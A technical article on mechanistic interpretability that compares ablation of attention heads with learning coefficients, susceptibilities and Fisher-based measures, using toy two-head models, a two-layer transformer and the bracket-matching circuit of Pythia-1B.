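With A fixed, the loss is $v^2o^2$. It stays at zero if only one of B's weights changes, but rises if both do, because B then adds unwanted output to a gain that was already right. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the rule for a loss of this form. If the loss is a product of variables raised to even powers, the coefficient is one divided by the largest power. Here both powers are 2, so the coefficient is 1/2. (The tie between them adds a logarithmic factor to the volume of permitted settings but does not change the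 exponent.)

A working head with two weights, $g = vo$ with $v = o = 1$, also has a coefficient of 1/2, because the loss constrains only the product of the weights. By this measure, a head that supplies the whole signal is as complex as one that supplies nothing.

A finite-resolution estimate separates the two heads somewhat better. When B has $v = o = 0$, the loss has no curvature in any direction, so the quadratic formula gives zero. Sampling from the actual loss with $\tau = 10$ and $\rho = 1$ gives about 0.29, compared with 0.476 for A. But this separation depends on both of B's weights being zero. If B still reads its input at full strength, with $v = 1$ and $o = 0$, the curvature with respect to $o$ is 2 and the formula gives 0.476, so B looks as constrained as A even though it contributes nothing to the output.

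A similar effect occurs in mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several bell curves. Drton and Plummer simulated samples of 50 to 100 points and fitted a blend of two bell curves of known width. The theoretical coefficient was 3/2 when the data came from two bell curves and 3/4 when they came from one. The simulation results corresponded to 1.49 and 0.81. A model with only one such bell curve has a coefficient of 1/2, so adding a second curve raises the coefficient by 1/4 even when the data came from one.

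### Constrained, not used

The table collects the results, with estimates at $s = 10$. "Pair" is the exact coefficient of both heads together.

| Arrangement | Head | Cost of ablating it | Cost of ablating both | Coefficient | Estimate | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | A or B | 0.25 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.476 | 1/2 |
| Switched backup | A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.476 | 1/2 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
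| Proportional repair | A | 0.09 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.321 | 1/2 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Rarely needed head | A | 0.99 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.476 | 1 |
| | B | 0.01 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.083 | |
| Switched-off head | A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.476 | 1/2 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.29 | |

A positive coefficient shows that the loss constrains a head's weights, but not that the model uses the head's output. Head A in the switched backup and head B in the switched-off arrangement both have a coefficient of 1/2 and an ablation effect of zero, yet A produces the entire signal and B produces nothing. A high coefficient with no ablation effect can therefore occur either when a backup hides a head's contribution or when the head is idle.

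Measuring the pair's coefficient also does not show whether two heads share the work or one is idle. When they share the work, each head has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does the pair. The coefficients are the same when one head works and the other is switched off. Joint ablation separates these cases. Removing both heads does twice the single ablations' total damage when the heads share the work, and the same total damage when one is idle. For the switched backup, the damage is 0 for each single ablation and 1 for the joint ablation.

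Ji and colleagues use another measure that separates the cases without removing anything. They scale a head's existing output slightly up or down and compute the curvature of the loss with respect to that scaling. This curvature is 2 for A in the switched backup, as if A worked alone, and zero for the switched-off head, which has no output to scale. The measure still gives zero for an inactive backup, and proportional repair reduces this curvature just as it reduces the curvature with respect to the weights.

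### The same comparison for a full-sized head

A classical result in singular learning theory shows that an idle head's coefficient is large enough to matter, at least for a simplified head. A real head has thousands of weights, and its coefficient when idle could in principle still be too small to matter.

In a transformer with residual stream width $d = 256$ and head size $h = 32$, each head reads the stream through a $32 \times 256$ value matrix and writes to it through a $256 \times 32$ output matrix. If the attention pattern stays fixed, the two matrices affect what the head writes only through their product. The rank $r$ of that product is the number of independent directions in which the head writes. It is 0 for an idle head and at most 32.

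Statisticians call the problem of learning such a product reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, worked out its learning coefficient together with Sumio Watanabe. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) restates the formula, which for equal input and output widths becomes

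$$\lambda = \min_{0 \le j \le h-r} \frac{2dr - r^2 + j(d-r) + (d-r-j)(h-r-j)}{2}$$

At full rank, $j$ can only be 0, and the coefficient is 7,680. At rank zero, the numerator is $8192 - 32j + j^2$, which is smallest at $j = 16$, so the coefficient is 3,968. Aoyagi's 2025 formula for networks of several linear layers gives the same two values when the layers have no bias terms.

The head has 16,384 weights, so its coefficient would be 8,192 if the loss constrained all of them. A full-rank head's coefficient is 512 lower, because the output matrix can undo a recombination of the head's 32 internal channels in the value matrix. An idle head's coefficient is still more than half that of a full-rank head.

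The coefficient rises with the number of directions a head writes in, to 4,920 at rank 8 and 5,856 at rank 16. But a head that writes in a single direction has a coefficient of 4,088, only 3% more than an idle head, and one direction might be enough to copy a feature from an earlier token to the current one. A ranking by coefficient could easily separate high-rank heads from idle ones, but would struggle to separate simple heads from idle ones.

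The idle head can even have the higher coefficient of the two. The formula gives the lowest coefficient among all weight settings that produce the same output, and other settings can have higher ones. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses linear networks with this property to test sampling methods, because one network then supplies many different known values. For an idle head, the coefficient ranges from 3,968 to 4,096. It reaches 4,096 when the output matrix is zero and the value matrix has full rank, because all 8,192 output weights are then constrained. A head that writes in one direction has a lower coefficient, 4,088, at its least constrained setting.

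These figures assume that the loss is a squared error to which all 256 output directions contribute, and that the head's inputs vary in all 256 directions. Real models probably meet neither condition, which would lower the coefficients of both idle and working heads. The calculation also leaves out the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends. Including them would probably widen the gap, because a working head usually depends on attending to the right place, and an idle head has no output for its attention to affect.

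These figures are exact values, and an estimate for an idle head could be much lower, as it was for the switched-off head with $v = o = 0$. Inaccurate sampling is a separate problem, which researchers can check for in linear networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* compared its estimator with the known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling algorithms on networks of similar size and found that the most accurate was a version of the standard method that adapts its step size to each weight. A better sampler brings the estimate closer to the true coefficient, but the true coefficient for an idle head of this size is around 4,000.

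## Learning coefficients and susceptibilities against ablation in a two-layer transformer

Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that uses singular learning theory to study neural networks, have compared both developmental measures with ablation in one small language model. Wang and colleagues compared learning coefficients with ablation, and Baker and colleagues later did the same for susceptibilities. The model is a good place to test the self-repair explanation because it has only two layers, so no later head or MLP can respond when a head in the second layer is ablated.

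### The model and the sampler

The model has about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. Each of its two layers has eight attention heads, the residual stream has 256 dimensions, and the vocabulary has 5,000 tokens. The researchers trained it for about 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile. They number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1, the second layer.

Earlier work divided the training into five stages. The model first learns common pairs of tokens and then multigrams, which are longer sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. Previous-token heads begin to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, which ends around step 17,500. The model converges during the fifth stage.

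Both developmental measures are averages over small random changes to the weights. The researchers generate these changes with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is essentially training with added noise. Each step updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla \ell(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss $\ell$, the second pulls the weights back towards their trained values $w^*$, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. To study one head, Wang and colleagues update only that head's weights. The estimated learning coefficient is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss over the draws. They used $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, with four independent chains of 200 draws.

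In the notation of the two-head model, $\tau = n\beta$ and $\rho^2 = 1/\gamma$, so these settings give a resolution of $s = 30/200 = 0.15$. The estimate therefore mainly measures steepness in directions with curvature well below about 6.7.

The results also depend on the settings. When Wang and colleagues measured the whole model's coefficient on various kinds of text, some stage boundaries differed from those in earlier work by up to about a thousand steps. They thought this was most likely because they had raised $n\beta$ from 23 to 30. Baker and colleagues say sampling quality is the main limitation of their method. Successive draws are correlated, and running several chains only partly solves this. A badly tuned sampler can also drift away from the trained weights. For susceptibilities to single tokens, they used a stronger pull toward those weights ($\gamma = 300$) but only 100 draws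 per chain, and estimated the loss on batches of 16 texts.

### Learning-coefficient curves and head types

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout training. The curves begin close together and then diverge, and clustering them by similarity recovered the head types. In layer 1 it separated the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, from six multigram heads. In layer 0 the types are two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), a current-token head (0:5), which attends to the token it is processing, and five multigram heads.

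Each layer had only eight curves, so the standard clustering-quality scores were of little use and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. Four algorithms produced nearly the same groups in layer 1, but in layer 0 they disagreed about whether 0:5 or the multigram head 0:0 should split off first. The groups fitted to this training run mostly carried over to three other runs with different random initial weights, although the method misplaced a few heads.

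The match between curves and head types depends partly on ablation. Wang and colleagues identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads mainly from where they attend, but used mean ablation to work out what the other heads do. For each head, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most when they ablated it, and checked which patterns those tokens followed. They also counted each head's memorized multigrams from these lists. They report that multigram heads with higher coefficients have memorized more multigrams, but this compares the coefficient with a quantity derived from ablation. It is evidence that the two methods agree about these heads, and it cannot show that the coefficient finds something ablation misses.

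The procedure also shows that ablation can characterise a head with a small average effect, because every head has 1,000 tokens that its removal affects most, even if the overall loss barely changes.

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, end training with nearly equal learning coefficients on the Pile, but on computer code the coefficient of 1:6 is clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. Ablation supported this, since the tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those whose predictions worsened most without 1:7.

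The coefficients on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6. To check, the researchers ablated one head at a time and tracked how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, a common measure of how well a model uses context. With either head ablated, this benefit appeared around when the other head's coefficient peaked. Either head can evidently support the use of context without the other, so their functions overlap.

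In another case, the coefficients helped the researchers decide what to ablate. They measured each head's coefficient using a one-layer transformer's predictions as the data, so that only simple patterns counted. The coefficients of the layer 0 multigram heads began to fall in the third stage, suggesting that these heads were losing information about simple multigrams. The researchers suspected that the heads had started to prepare input for layer 1. They then mean-ablated the layer 0 multigram heads but let the change reach only head 1:5, which predicts closing brackets. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at about the point in training they had predicted. The effect on sentences without nesting was small by the end of training. Measuring the average loss after an ordinary ablation would have mixed this role with everything else the heads do.

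### How the learning coefficients compare with ablation scores

Wang and colleagues also ablated every head at checkpoints throughout training and recorded the rise in average loss. They tried zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation. Resample ablation replaced the head's output on each text with its output on another text from the same batch of 25.

At the end of training, ranking the heads by resample ablation gave almost the same order as ranking them by learning coefficient. The Hessian trace, which is the total curvature of the loss over all directions in a head's weights, gave a similar order, as one would expect if the estimated coefficient partly measures steepness. Wang and colleagues do not quantify the agreement, but the ablation and coefficient rankings could not have been so close if many heads in this model had high coefficients and negligible ablation effects.

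The disagreements concern how the scores develop during training:

| Head | Ablation score | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 (multigram) | Much higher than for other multigram heads until the last stage | Somewhat higher, but with a similar curve |
| 0:5 (current-token) | Rises from the second stage, peaks in the fourth, then falls | Stands out more clearly |
| 1:6 (induction) | Curve differs from the multigram heads' but is not clearly distinct | Clearly separate from the multigram heads |
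| 1:7 (induction) | Rises sharply in the fourth stage | Clearly separate from the multigram heads |

Ablation is the more revealing method for head 0:0. Partway through training, this head spreads its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it later becomes an ordinary multigram head. Its ablation scores distinguish it from other heads while it attends to spaces, but its learning coefficient is a better predictor of its later role.

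The choice of replacement value mattered less. The three kinds of ablation gave curves of similar shape, except that head 1:3 had an early peak only under zero ablation, probably because only zero ablation removes a head's constant output. Wang and colleagues thought resample ablation distinguished the types of head best, but they used mean ablation elsewhere because the practical differences were small. They consider ablation and the learning coefficient complementary. Ablation usually takes less compute, but it has less theory behind it, and they see the number of ways to do it as a sign of this.

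Head 1:6 is the best candidate for a head whose importance ablation underestimates. It is useful, but its ablation scores distinguish it less clearly than its coefficient does. No later head can compensate for it because it is in the last layer, but 1:7 performs a similar function in parallel. Two of the four training runs produced only one induction head, which suggests that a second is not essential. Ablating 1:6 and 1:7 together would show how much their functions overlap, but Wang and colleagues report only separate ablations. Even 1:6 is not a case where the coefficient is high and the ablation score is low, because induction heads have low final coefficients. It stands out because of the shape of its coefficient curve.

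Heads in the same layer do overlap in other small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how Pythia-14M uses context to interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating two heads in layer 3 together damaged that layer's representations much more than ablating either alone. The researchers measured the damage in layer 3, so it did not depend on how later layers responded.

### The induction circuit in the susceptibilities

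Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the same model. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, legal opinions and scientific papers, and put the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They applied principal component analysis to each layer separately, which finds the pattern of joint variation that accounts for the most variance, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

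| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
| Layer 1 | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

The first component is almost the same for every head. Susceptibilities tend to be positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that this component reflects how the model divides text into words.

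The second component separates the induction circuit from the rest of the model. It has positive weights on the previous-token and current-token heads in layer 0 and on the two induction heads in layer 1, and negative weights on all the other heads. Repeated sequences are at one end of the component and word endings at the other. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences and that the other heads suppress them.

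The component explains only 0.39% of the variance, but this is 45% of what the first component leaves over. It also picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs, although different heads had become the induction heads. There are 36 ways to choose one or two of the eight layer 1 heads, so random selection would find the right ones in all four runs about once in 1.7 million attempts. Sampling noise is therefore not a plausible explanation.

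The result depends on treating each layer separately. When Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) combined all 16 heads in one table in *Embryology of a Language Model*, the second component accounted for 2.62% of the variance but mainly separated layer 0 heads from layer 1 heads. The induction-circuit heads stood out only when compared with others in their own layer.

The dominant first component may come partly from the way susceptibility is defined. For one head and one token, let $\phi$ be the rise in overall loss, $\ell$ the loss on that token and $L$ the overall loss. Baker and colleagues use two sets of draws, one in which only the head's weights vary and one in which all weights vary. If subscripts mark the two kinds of average, their formula becomes

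$$\hat\chi = -\text{Cov}_{\text{head}}[\phi,\ \ell - L] + \langle\phi\rangle_{\text{head}}\Big(\langle \ell - L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle \ell - L\rangle_{\text{head}}\Big)$$

The first term describes the head. The second depends on how much the token's loss rises when the whole model is perturbed, and this quantity, $\langle \ell - L\rangle_{\text{all}}$, is the same for every head. Loss can rise most on tokens that the model predicts well, so the second term should raise their susceptibilities for all heads. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences are often easy to predict, which fits the first component. Baker and colleagues do not report the two terms separately, so the size of the shared contribution is unknown.

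### Susceptibility and ablation loss token by token

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation on individual tokens to check whether the two gave different information. They zero-ablated a head, recorded the change in loss on each token, and plotted it against the head's susceptibility for that token. The plots cover two multigram heads, 0:0 and 1:2, each on computer code and on mathematics problems, and the correlation was negligible in all four cases. The plots include no induction heads, where the two measures would be most likely to agree.

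Another example is head 1:4 on a legal text. Repeated sequences in the text stand out because the head's susceptibilities are positive on them. Neither the model's original losses nor the changes in loss after ablating the head show this pattern. If a positive value means suppression, the susceptibilities suggest that the head works against repetition. Wang and colleagues had used ablation to classify 1:4 as a multigram head, involved in phrases common in news articles and in constructions such as "prevent ... from".

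### Could compensation hide the role of head 1:4?

Baker and colleagues mention in their review of related work that self-repair can obscure the effects of ablation. However, 1:4 is in the last layer, so no other head or MLP can respond to its removal. (*Embryology of a Language Model* at one point lists MLP weights among the model's parts, but elsewhere it describes the model as attention-only, as do the two other papers.)

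That leaves the final normalization and parallel redundancy. Wang and colleagues say that the model includes layer normalization but not where. They built it with the TransformerLens library, whose models normally apply normalization just before the output matrix, so this one probably does too. But normalization multiplies the gap between any two logits by the same factor. That factor could hide the head's effect on the gap between a token and its rival only if it changed by exactly the right amount at each repeated token, which is very unlikely.

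Parallel redundancy can hide the effect of a last-layer head only through saturation. Suppose 1:4 lowers a repeated token's logit by 1. If the token still leads its only serious rival by 6, removing the head reduces the loss by less than 0.002, too little to see in the plot. If the token leads by only 1, removing the head reduces the loss by 0.19. Saturation would therefore require the model to be almost certain of the repeated tokens, so their original losses should be conspicuously low, but in the example they are not.

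Comparing heads 0:0 and 1:2 also suggests that self-repair is not the main reason for the missing correlation. Layer 1 can compensate for the loss of 0:0, but no layer comes after 1:2. If self-repair were the main reason, the correlation should be clearer for 1:2 than for 0:0, but it is negligible for both.

### Other explanations for the missing correlation

The first component, which the heads share, is large enough on its own to make the correlation negligible. In layer 1, it accounts for an average of 99.14% of the variance in a head's susceptibilities. If the remaining 0.86% matched the ablation effects perfectly and the shared component was unrelated to them, the correlation would still be only $\sqrt{0.0086}$, or about 0.09 in magnitude. For a layer 0 head, it would be 0.22. The plots therefore provide little evidence about whether the head-specific part of a susceptibility agrees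 with ablation. A better test would remove the shared component before comparing the remainder with the ablation effects.

Small weight changes and complete removal also respond to different features of the loss. Let $u$ be a small change to one of the head's weights, with positive and negative values equally likely. Suppose that it raises the overall loss by $\tfrac12 mu^2$ and changes the loss on one token by $gu + \tfrac12 hu^2$. Because $u$ is symmetric, $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated, and the slope $g$ drops out of the covariance. If $u$ is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the part of the susceptibility that comes from the head itself is

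$$-\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell - L\big] = -\tfrac12\, m\,(h - m)\,\sigma^4$$

Ablation, by contrast, moves the head's output in one particular direction, so the slope matters and often dominates.

For example, two tokens might each have a probability of one half against a single rival. The head raises the first token's logit by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. Removing the head increases the first token's loss by 0.62 and reduces the second's by 0.38. But the two losses have the same curvature with respect to the strength of the head's output, so in this approximation the tokens have the same susceptibility.

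This casts doubt on the labels "expression" and "suppression". When the quadratic approximation holds, the sign of this part of the susceptibility shows only whether the token's loss is more or less sharply curved than the overall loss, not whether the head pushes the token's probability up or down. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, so the sign may still carry some information about direction. Baker and colleagues compared a head's average susceptibility for a token with the average direct effect of the head's output weights on that token's logit, and found almost no relationship. But they averaged the effect over the head's internal channels, whose signs are arbitrary because flipping a channel's sign in both the value and output matrices leaves the head unchanged. The test could therefore have missed a real relationship.

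Signed scores can also cancel when researchers add them up over a dataset. For head 0:0 on ordinary web text, the positive susceptibilities sum to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095, so the total is close to zero. Ablation effects cancel in the same way for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small. Cancellation can make a head look unimportant on average by either measure, but it cannot explain a missing correlation between scores for individual tokens.

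Sampling noise probably contributes, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If noise made up half of the variance in the susceptibilities, it would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 only to 0.35, and it would have to make up 99% to reduce it to 0.05. Susceptibilities averaged over tokens also matched separately estimated values for whole datasets, with a correlation of 0.958, but this check mostly tests broad differences between datasets. The small part that distinguishes one head from another on a single token could be far noisier. Baker and colleagues repeated the component analysis with ten different selections of tokens and found little change, but this tests the choice of tokens and not the sampler.

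Two versions of the same ablation can give nearly uncorrelated scores. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing a head in GPT-2 small. The correct way is to zero the head's output before the attention layer's output matrix combines the heads. A common mistake is to zero part of the layer's output afterwards, when each number already mixes contributions from all the heads. On a copying task, the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. A correlation near zero therefore does not establish that one method has found structure the other missed, although nothing in the account by Baker and colleagues suggests that they made this mistake.

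For head 1:4, the shared component offers a simpler explanation than hidden suppression. Repeated sequences tend to have positive susceptibilities for most heads, especially the layer 1 multigram heads, including 1:4. The second component shows that the multigram heads differ from the induction heads on repeated sequences. But it only contrasts the two groups, so it would look the same if the induction heads promoted repetition and the multigram heads had no effect on it.

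The alternatives are easy to test in this model. If heads 1:0 to 1:5 suppress repetition, their direct contributions should lower the logits of repeated tokens relative to those of other tokens, and ablating all six heads should make repetition more likely. Baker and colleagues report neither measurement.

### Susceptibilities in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. They removed the shared component and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities across the heads, which gave 510 clusters. Many reflect a token's function. For example, asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from those used for italics, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share a cluster.

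As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a model's activations with only a few active features at a time. About half of the clusters, 259 of the 510, matched a feature in the larger Pythia-70M. This is evidence that the clusters are not an artefact of the sampler, because the autoencoders use activations and no weight changes. But the main experiments include no ablation. Although the model's heads respond alike to the tokens in a cluster, removing any particular head might not change how the model predicts them.

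The clusters from Pythia-14M also remained recognisable in the susceptibilities of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, when they looked for them directly in the larger models. They suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, but larger models may also respond to more patterns at once. The measurements are also expensive because each head needs its own set of draws. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B.

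*Embryology of a Language Model* contains a possible example of structure that single-head ablation would miss. It follows the susceptibilities of the 3-million-parameter model through training. Apart from the induction circuit, the most noticeable development was a group of space tokens that separated from other tokens according to how many spaces came before them. The researchers suggest that the model learns to count spaces, perhaps using many heads together. They did not test this with ablation, and propose it as a target for later circuit analysis. The pattern might also arise without counting, because a long run of spaces could make another space easier to predict. Ablating groups of heads and measuring the loss after runs of different lengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

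## Redundant heads in the bracket circuit of Pythia-1B

The two-layer transformer leaves little room for self-repair, and researchers identified some of its heads' roles using the same ablations they later compared with the developmental measures. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. They first used interventions alone to find the components that match brackets, then compared developmental measures with ablation for all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 published training checkpoints. The circuit includes a group of eight heads that look unimportant for part of training when ablated one at a time, so the study can test whether developmental measures detect such a group.

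### A circuit found by interventions alone

The inputs are strings of nested brackets of up to four types. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the one that matches the most recent unclosed bracket. Ji and colleagues scored the model by its contrast, the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. Its top prediction is the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the 5,475 positions scored. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

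To find the circuit, the researchers zero-ablated each component in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until 80% of the contrast returned. They then used attention patterns, path patching and linear probes to assign roles to 26 components. The eight heads and the MLP of layer 0, the first layer, encode the current token and add information about earlier tokens. Eight components in layers 1 to 5 track the open brackets, five later heads retrieve the type of bracket that must close next, and four late MLPs shape the prediction.

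Removing the directions that encode the open brackets from the eight tracking components reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing equally many random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the circuit, although the circuit may not be complete.

Other models also seem to spread bracket matching over many components. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined balanced parentheses in seven models, including Pythia-6.9B. A few components had high recall, meaning they promoted an answer on most prompts that called for it, but none had high precision, so they also promoted it where it was wrong.

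### A weight change is an activation patch

Suppose an experimenter changes a head's weights by $u$, and that this changes the head's output on text $x$ by $\Delta o(x;u)$. The experimenter then restores the original weights, runs the model again, and adds $\Delta o(x;u)$ to the head's output at every position. Everything outside the head receives the same inputs in both runs, so the predictions must be the same:

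$$p_{\theta+u}(\cdot \mid x) = p_{\theta}^{\,\text{patch}[\Delta o(u)]}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. Ji and colleagues checked this for one MLP and one head. The patches reproduced the altered model's log-probabilities exactly for the MLP and to within about 0.00002 for the head, a difference due to rounding.

Some patches have no equivalent weight change. An experimenter can insert any vector on any text, but a single weight change has to produce the altered outputs on all texts at once. Zero ablation does have an equivalent, because setting a head's output weights to zero removes its output on every text. The researchers ablated heads this way.

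The equivalence confirms that a developmental measure records a total effect, including any self-repair. It can differ from ablation only because its changes are smaller or point in other directions.

### The Fisher trace, the count and the gain Fisher

Ji and colleagues measured weight changes and ablations on the same scale. Their loss $K(u)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions to the altered ones, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when $u=0$, and for small changes it is approximately

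$$K(u) \approx \tfrac12\, u^\top F u$$

where $F$ is the component's Fisher matrix. Each weight change is in units of the typical size of the weights in its matrix. The eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $F$ are the curvatures along independent directions, of which a single head has about 2.1 million.

The Fisher trace adds up all these curvatures (Ji and colleagues include a factor of one half):

$$A = \tfrac12 \sum_i \mu_i$$

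The count of constrained directions is the finite-resolution estimate from the two-head model, taken at a high resolution of $s = 10^6$:

$$q = \tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

Unlike the trace, the count hardly registers how steep a constrained direction is.

The gain Fisher is the output-scaling curvature from the two-head model, and it uses only one direction. When the component's output is multiplied by $1+g$, it is

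$$F_{gg} = \left.\frac{\partial^2 K}{\partial g^2}\right|_{g=0}$$

For small $g$, the predictions change by about $\tfrac12 g^2F_{gg}$. Zero ablation corresponds to $g=-1$, so the gain Fisher measures the effect of a small first step toward ablation.

### Agreement with single ablations

At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the estimated learning coefficients and the effects of zero ablation was 0.64 across the 144 components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. The coefficients were estimated at a low resolution, $s=10$, where they ranked components almost identically to the Fisher trace (rank correlation 0.997). The 0.64 correlation therefore reflects total curvature more than the number of directions.

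Ji and colleagues also checked whether curvature alone could explain the learning coefficient. For weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions, the correction to the curvature-based estimate was typically below 0.1%.

The comparison over time used changes between consecutive checkpoints. The table gives median rank correlations over the 144 components, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The figures for the count and the gain Fisher are also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

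| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace tracks the overall trend in ablation effects across the model about as well as it tracks the effect of ablating that component. Most of the association is this shared trend, but some is specific to the component, since in 82% of cases the trace matched the component's own ablation effect better than it typically matched another component's.

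A head's Fisher trace can change because other parts of the model change. The researchers built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. For 33 components, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the changes in the trace, later parts of the model for 44%, and earlier parts for 35%. Late in training, the traces rose mainly because the components' inputs had changed. A rising trace is therefore weak evidence that the head is learning something new.

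The gain Fisher agrees with ablation far better, with a correlation of 0.98 for levels. But the two are nearly the same measurement. In the earlier example of ten heads that share one job, both make each head look unimportant. The gain Fisher has an advantage only when compensation starts after a large loss, and the high correlation gives no sign that this is common in Pythia-1B. (A backup that always hid the same fraction of a head's effect would leave the correlation high, so the evidence is not conclusive.)

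The gain Fisher agrees less with ablation inside the circuit. Across the circuit's 26 components, it correlates with ablation at 0.87 in levels and 0.80 in changes, compared with 0.99 and 0.98 for the other components. Self-repair could be one reason, but the study does not test this. The count does much worse in the circuit, where its correlation with ablation in changes is only 0.09, compared with 0.47 elsewhere. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components gain influence along directions the loss already constrains, which a count cannot measure.

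### Eight heads with little effect on their own

The eight heads in layer 0 provide the test of redundancy. Ji and colleagues ablated them one at a time and all together at several checkpoints. The table lists the resulting drops in contrast alongside two developmental measures. The fourth column is the sum of the heads' individual Fisher traces, and the last is the sum of their individual learning coefficients minus the learning coefficient of the whole group.

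| Training step | Drop from joint ablation | Sum of single drops | Summed Fisher traces | Shortfall of the joint coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 1.7% |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 2.1% |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 5.8% |

At step 32,000, the intact model's contrast is 3.55. Removing all eight heads together lowers it by 79%, but the drops from removing each head alone add up to only 2%. Cancellation between helpful and harmful heads explains little of this gap, because the absolute values of the drops sum to only 0.46. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that attention in layer 0 hardly matters to the task.

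By the end of training, the drop from joint ablation is only 17% larger than the sum of the drops from single ablations, although the intact model's contrast is almost unchanged at 3.54. Joint ablation therefore reveals far more than single ablation in the middle of training, but not in the finished model.

This redundancy differs from the simplest parallel kind, in which each head adds a separate contribution to the contrast, a difference between logits. In that case, the single drops would sum to the joint drop. The discrepancy must arise in the later layers that read the heads' combined output, because nothing within layer 0 can respond to the loss of a head. Those layers may compensate when one head is missing, or they may need only part of the combined signal. The experiments do not show which later components are responsible.

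### Developmental measures of the group

Ji and colleagues predicted that the sum of the eight Fisher traces would follow the effects of the single ablations and not the effect of the joint one. From one checkpoint to the next, the sum of the traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the summed single effects and 0.03 with the joint effect.

These two figures exaggerate the difference because the first uses the change in all the predictions to measure the effect of ablation, while the second uses the contrast. When both use the contrast, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, with overlapping 95% intervals (0.06 to 0.40 and −0.15 to 0.20).

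The levels in the table still support the prediction. Between steps 8,000 and 32,000, the joint effect doubles while the summed traces rise by only about an eighth. Between step 32,000 and the end of training, the summed traces more than double while the joint effect falls by 44%. Measuring the group's Fisher trace would add no information, because it equals the sum of its members' traces.

The trace gave at most a weak signal distinguishing these heads from others, and the signal faded as the group became more important. At step 8,000 the heads had an average trace of 0.021, about twice the 0.010 average of five control heads that the researchers had chosen at random. By step 32,000, when the joint ablation effect was much larger, the averages were 0.023 and 0.018.

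The size of the shortfall in the joint coefficient is also a poor guide to the redundancy that ablation reveals. The shortfall is largest at the end of training, when joint and single ablations nearly agree. At step 32,000 it is less than twice a conservative estimate of its sampling error. It is still reasonable for Ji and colleagues to present the final shortfall of 5.8% as confirmation that the heads' weights constrain overlapping directions.

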